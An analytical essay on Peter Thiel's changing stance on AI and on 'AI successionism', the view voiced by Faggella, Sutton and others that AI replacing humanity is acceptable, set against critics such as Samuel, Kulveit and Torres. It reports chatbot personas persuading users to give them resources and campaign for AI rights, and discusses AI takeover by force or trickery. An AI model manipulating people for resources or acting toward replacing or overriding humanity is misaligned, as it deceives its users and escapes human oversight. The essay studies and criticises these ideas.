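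Thiel's position has changed a lot since his early gifts to MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The change was probably gradual. A reader who commented on *Thiel on AI and Racing with China*, a 2024 podcast transcript, thought Thiel was growing more sympathetic to people who fear AI, and that he expected humanity to succeed in shutting it down. If that reader understood him correctly, Thiel still expects this but has since lost his sympathy for those people.

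Lichtenberg objects that this theology ends the debate, because nobody can discuss a rule on AI in good faith with someone who thinks its supporters serve the Antichrist. Thiel says they do so unwittingly, which leaves room to persuade them. But he also needs to show that limits on AI would lead to a world government, since treaties have restricted nuclear weapons for more than half a century without producing one.

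The essay draws on a 1900 novella by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov. In Lichtenberg's retelling, an old monk at a church council asks the Antichrist what he personally believes about Christ. The Antichrist cannot answer, and his silence reveals who he is. People who have seen the Douthat clip may notice a resemblance to Thiel's pause, although Thiel did answer the question.

In March 2026 Thiel took the lectures to Rome, where Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the pope on AI, accused him of heresy. In *L'hérésie américaine*, Benanti (2026) calls Thiel a political theologian and sees Palantir as the practical form of a worldview that challenges the dogmas of democratic modernity, so his charge is about power more than about bodies.

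"Pelagianism" would describe the charge against remaking human beings more exactly than Stern's suggestion, "sci-fi Gnosticism". The Gnostics of the early Christian centuries hoped to free the soul from the body, whereas Thiel turned down uploading because he wants to keep his body. Pelagianism, which the Church condemned in the fifth century, teaches that people can become good enough for God largely by their own efforts. This is close to what Douthat objected to in the interview. Thiel usually replies that people do such work with God's help.

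Thiel's opinion of AI seems to have changed less than his opinion of its critics. The headline of his December interview with The Spectator, *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), does not suggest that he has become an enthusiast. Grimberg (2026) reports in *Deutschland, ein Springer-Märchen* that when the publisher Axel Springer gave Thiel its annual award in Berlin on 24 September 2026, a film at the ceremony listed AI among the fields he had entered years before anyone else cared. The headline and the film may both be right, since an investor can back DeepMind early and still dislike the excitement that follows. The remarks by Thiel that Grimberg reports from the evening are about young Berliners who vote for the Left party, not AI.

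Four days later he began another series in Nashville, about six hours of lectures over four Mondays. *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures* (Motycka) reports that the organisers allowed no journalists, pens or notebooks, but the Nashville Scene had recordings within an hour of the first lecture. Much of what Thiel said there about AI was about the people who want to restrain it. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) quotes him as saying that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". He accused Barack Obama of opposing AI because it is unpopular, and Pope Leo XIV of using it to distract from the Church's abuse scandals.

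The pope had published an encyclical in May 2026, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. He has warned that reliance on the technology could change what it means to be human, which is very close to the subject of Douthat's question. In the passages that Tuddenham reports, Thiel attacked the pope's motives but did not address the warning or return to the pause.

In the third lecture, on 12 October, he repeated his account of how the atom bomb made people afraid of science and a class of managers grew up to handle the fear. *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026), a hostile report by someone who attended, quotes him as saying that people like Yudkowsky have crippled progress in AI and other technologies, and that this has harmed mankind. So he still presents his case as being on humanity's side. He and Yudkowsky disagree about which danger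 is greater, and Yudkowsky thinks it is that the machines may kill everyone.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the pace at which its models gain new abilities, so that safety work could catch up. Tuddenham notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed him. Thiel had applied his description of the legionnaires to activists and safety researchers. It now came close to covering the heads of the largest AI companies, although Amodei was not asking for a world government.

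## Do other technology leaders accept a successor to humanity?

Comment's editorial treated Thiel's pause as a sign of what the people who build technology privately believe. Others in the industry have spoken more openly about a successor, and some think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, a view now known as AI successionism.

The idea of a successor to humanity is much older than the current AI boom. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, traces it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1987 looked forward to machines that would call themselves humanity's descendants and that people could be proud of. Moravec also expected human minds to move from their bodies into code. Many later enthusiasts want only to become machines or only to be succeeded by them.

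### The "Worthy Successor" meetings

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues that the purpose of building advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond people that they would want it to replace them. In June 2025, the month of Thiel's interview, he held a symposium on the subject in a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. Tangermann, in *Perchance to Dream*, quotes Faggella as saying the guests included founders of AI companies worth up to $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) Because Faggella hosted the event, his account is weak evidence of who came, and it doesn't show what the guests thought.

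The journalist Sigal Samuel attended Faggella's meeting at the New York Academy of Sciences that September. Her report, Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), says that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came, along with staff of think tanks that shape US AI policy. The organisers let her name only the keynote speakers. Faggella told the audience that they could tie their morals "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions", and they applauded loudly.

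Over cocktails afterwards, the guests wanted different things. Some were transhumanists who hoped to preserve a version of humanity. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with people and then direct its own evolution, and accepted that only a select group of humans would survive. A researcher at a major AI company said it was fine if nobody survived, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." He plainly meant extinction, which makes his remark much stronger evidence than anything Thiel said. But his reason is poor, because a library also preserves what people wrote, and nobody would say that a murdered people had survived just because their books still existed.

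Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed with the meeting's premise and told attendees that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said that this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree" with him. Faggella is successionism's best-known organiser, and his joke suggests that he considers it a fringe view, although Samuel writes that it is not.

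### The "cheerful apocalyptics"

Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and researcher at Microsoft, said in an interview that Torres quoted in July 2025 that he met many AI workers who believe "it would be good to wipe out people". He said some of them do not want a "bio baby", because a child might make them feel attached to the biological world.

David Price followed this up in an October 2025 essay for the Wall Street Journal, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length. Price had thought that people in AI were either optimists, who expected to keep it in line with human interests, or pessimists, who wanted to stop before it killed everyone. He then came across people who did not mind if it pushed humanity aside, and called them the Cheerful Apocalyptics. He called their view "a niche position in the AI world" with influential believers. Lanier told him that they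 were few but held "stations of great influence". This is compatible with Lanier's earlier "many", since someone who goes to AI conferences for years can meet many members of a small minority.

Price's most eminent source is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in March 2025. Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton answered that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species eventually go extinct. If people really were "holding the universe back", he thought, "it would be OK".

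Sutton's answer is far more radical than that of Thiel, who said yes to human survival and added a wish. Sutton accepted extinction on a demanding condition, and in these extracts he doesn't explain how anyone would find out whether it had been met. His comparison with children also doesn't support accepting extinction, because parents who have given up control of a grown child still expect the police to stop that child from killing them. Sutton is eminent as a scientist, but as Landymore points out in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, he does not run a big technology company or design its models.

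### The argument for a successor

These remarks share an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. What matters morally is minds and their experiences, whatever species they belong to.
2. AI could have more experiences than humans, or better ones, and spread them much further.
3. Preferring humans to such an AI is therefore a prejudice.
4. So people should let the AI take over, even if humans die out.

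Faggella argues for a successor by comparing consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and says humanity may not be the best carrier. Lanier often hears loyalty to humans called a prejudice at AI gatherings, where some researchers regard it as "a reprehensible mind virus".

Many people accept the first premise in some form, including anyone who thinks that cruelty to an animal wrongs the animal. The second is a guess, because nobody knows whether software can feel anything. A machine could be much better than people at physics and still enjoy nothing. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone, because creating successors doesn't require humanity to end. Successionists also have to claim that there will be no room for both, or that humans would use up resources that better minds could put to better use.

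Samuel replies that nothing has value from a cosmic point of view. "It's always value to someone," she writes, "and we're valuable to us." If she is right, humanity doesn't have to justify its place by a neutral standard. But a conscious AI would be someone too, so although her reply supports people who refuse to make way for machines, it doesn't entitle them to mistreat a conscious one.

Other critics question who has the right to decide. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) complains that even hopeful visions of an AI future leave little room for human self-determination, and asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, similarly argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that most people want their children to inherit the future, so a successor would have to take over mainly by force or trickery. This objection would hold even if the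 AI were better than humans, just as a country has the right to govern itself even if its neighbour would govern it well. It would not rule out a handover that people freely chose. Kulveit allows that a wiser humanity might one day choose one, but he thinks successionists often defend that modest possibility and then treat it as a defence of whatever takeover is likely.

Teslo raises another objection, doubting that anyone could establish whether an AI is benevolent. Kulveit adds that AI may get better at persuasion without making progress in moral philosophy. Some personas of ChatGPT 4o, now an old model, persuaded users to give them resources and to campaign for AI rights. A more capable system might convince people that it deserved to replace them whether or not it did. The objection is harder for Faggella to answer because he speaks of forms of value that humans could never dream of,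 and people can't check a successor for something they can't imagine. This seems the most serious of the three objections because nobody would be left to correct a mistake.

### Kulveit's account of why the belief spreads

Kulveit focuses more on why people come to believe successionism than on whether it is true. Most people who build AI know the argument that it could end in disaster, which is hard to reconcile with their wish to think of themselves as good. Kulveit lists other sources of discomfort, such as grief at becoming obsolete, dread of a catastrophe, the wish to be on the winning side, and the habit of assuming that new technology makes life better. Successionism relieves all of these at once by presenting the builder as a hero and the end of humanity as a kind of birth, so it can spread whether or not it is true.

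People have long called humans violent apes, imagined machines as their children, and described progress as inevitable. Successionists combine these ideas and borrow the language of anti-racism campaigns, which can make defending humanity sound like bigotry. Kulveit suspects that chatbots may also spread successionism, because a chatbot persona that claims to be conscious can win human protectors.

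Kulveit does not predict that most AI workers will become successionists. He thinks they more commonly reassure themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for good people to build AI first. One reader objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that somebody could write much the same essay about people who fear AI. That is fair, although Kulveit does give counter-arguments in an appendix. A comforting belief may still be true. His account also fits Thiel badly, since Thiel complained in June 2025 that AI might change too little.

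### Musk's bootloader

Musk took humanity's side in the quarrel with Larry Page, so his more recent remarks attracted a lot of attention. They use the metaphor of a bootloader, a small program that runs when a computer starts, prepares the machine for its main software, and then has no further function.

Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, a March 2026 essay by Ginevra Davis, traces Musk's use of the word "bootloader". In August 2014 he hoped that people were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but added that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. In April 2025 he repeated the prediction without the hope or the "unfortunately". On 5 October 2026, he wrote on X that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

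*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the reactions to Musk's post. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, concluded that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought that Musk's "endgame is finally clear". Dean Ball of OpenAI took him to mean that people are building a successor species. Teslo read the post more mildly, writing that Musk "seems to now have made peace with this possibility". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) presents the post as a new version of his old warning, and Musk as still worried about AI safety.

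Read literally, Musk's post describes what would count as success for a bootloader. He does not say that humans ought to be one, or that they should disappear afterwards. He also founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, to help people merge with AI, which is why Samuel had tentatively classed him as a transhumanist. Only weeks before the post, he had backed Amodei's call for slower progress, which would be odd if he were happy for machines to take over on any terms. But over twelve years he has gone from describing the prospect as a misfortune to describing it as a success. That change is hard to explain away, so Teslo is probably closest to the truth.

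Davis is more comfortable with the metaphor. She argues that being a bootloader isn't necessarily bad, and compares it with what immigrants who came through Ellis Island did for other people. But those immigrants chose to go, and many went for the sake of their own children. Her line that "man evolved to mine the silicon", which Teslo quotes, also suggests that evolution had a purpose for humans, as programmers do for a bootloader, when it had none.

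### How common the view is

Estimates of how many technologists think this way vary widely, and they are based on conversations, not surveys. Torres called replacement by autonomous AI "wildly popular within Silicon Valley" in July 2025. Lanier thought few people believed in it. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews researchers at the leading AI companies off the record, told the podcaster Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that she did not think it was "the majority belief or common belief" there. Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for everyone to disappear if something better replaced them, but she doubts this view is common.

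None of them drew a random sample. Samuel went to a meeting organised for believers, and Teslo had lived in the city for only three weeks. Still, Lanier, Sun and Teslo all find the view alarming and have no obvious reason to play it down, so their agreement that it is rare deserves some weight. Even a rare view could do harm. Sun argues that because so few people have the skill to build the most advanced AI, their private beliefs matter out of proportion to their numbers.

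Samuel's evidence for the movement's influence includes the investor Marc Andreessen listing effective accelerationists among his "patron saints" and Sam Altman telling the movement's founder, "you cannot outaccelerate me". These remarks show enthusiasm for faster technological progress, which a person can want for the sake of profits or cures without accepting a successor to humanity. In a passage about technologists who have "embraced successionism", Samuel also mentions Thiel as a backer of privately run "startup cities", but the passage includes no statement by him about AI replacing anyone.

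A weaker attitude, which Sun calls "successionist-lite", seems to be more widespread. People with this attitude don't mind whether humans stay in charge. One influential person told Sun at a workshop that his real worry about the future was "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", by which he meant people. Teslo describes a related idea called "handover", in which humans survive but permanently give control of their future to a benevolent AI. An employee of a big AI company told Teslo that this was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better than everybody dying. The blogger Scott Alexander is more positive, and writes that he would rather let a fully aligned AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". *AI 2040* is a detailed plan that includes a handover, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its co-authors,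 has discussed the basic idea with Douthat.

A useful survey would have to distinguish these attitudes. If it asked AI researchers whether they would accept a successor to humanity, a yes could come from someone who does not mind extinction, someone who expects AI to govern, or someone who hopes to be uploaded. Douthat's first question to Thiel was similarly ambiguous. The people who would accept extinction have mostly been open about it. Sutton said so to a national newspaper, and Faggella rents halls for events on the subject, so there is little reason to infer their views from Thiel's pause.

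### Torres's objection, and where Thiel belongs

Torres (2026) has since argued, in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, that the term hides a larger group, who want posthumans to take over from the biological species but insist that those posthumans be "extensions of us". AI successionists would let separate machines displace people "like an invasive species let loose on an island", while the larger group would rather turn themselves into the new beings. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionists and expects them to argue in public about which kind of extinction is best.

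Torres's examples include Altman and Amodei. Altman has said that people must merge with machines to survive, and he signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains for uploading. Amodei has written that digital minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations".

Torres describes a programme to create or become posthumans and then replace humanity with them. Someone can accept the first step and reject the second, which Torres calls the coexistence view and considers hopeless. Torres argues that ordinary humans would soon die out because they would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that the posthumans wanted. Faggella's torch argument lacked this premise about resources, which Torres offers as a warning.

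The argument may be right as a forecast, although it assumes that posthumans would keep only what was useful to them. People have wiped out many species, but they also spend money protecting animals that are no use to anyone. The argument is less fair as a way of sorting people by what they want. Torres grants that Amodei would probably never say in public that humanity should die out, but still lists him with the pro-extinctionists. Someone who wrongly expects humans and posthumans to live side by side has made a terrible mistake without wishing for extinction.

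Thiel's place depends heavily on which of these definitions a critic uses.

| View | Does it describe Thiel? |
|---|---|
| AI should replace humanity (AI successionism) | No evidence that it does. He wants to keep his body and did not discuss replacement |
| Posthumans of any kind should supplant biological humans (pro-extinctionism) | Only if a rebuilt, immortal body is no longer human and nobody keeps the old kind |
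| Posthumans and ordinary humans should live side by side (coexistence) | Possibly. He did not say what should happen to people who decline the change |
| Humans should survive but let AI direct their future (handover) | Probably not. An AI that ran the world for everyone's safety would resemble his Antichrist |

The wider label might fit Thiel, but his wish to change the human body isn't enough to show that it does. Samuel, who wants to defeat the successionists, also says that "human" has never been a static category, and she criticises Pope Leo for accepting technology only as a remedy. Neither she nor Thiel thinks that people must stay as they are, though they would probably disagree about how much to change and who should decide.
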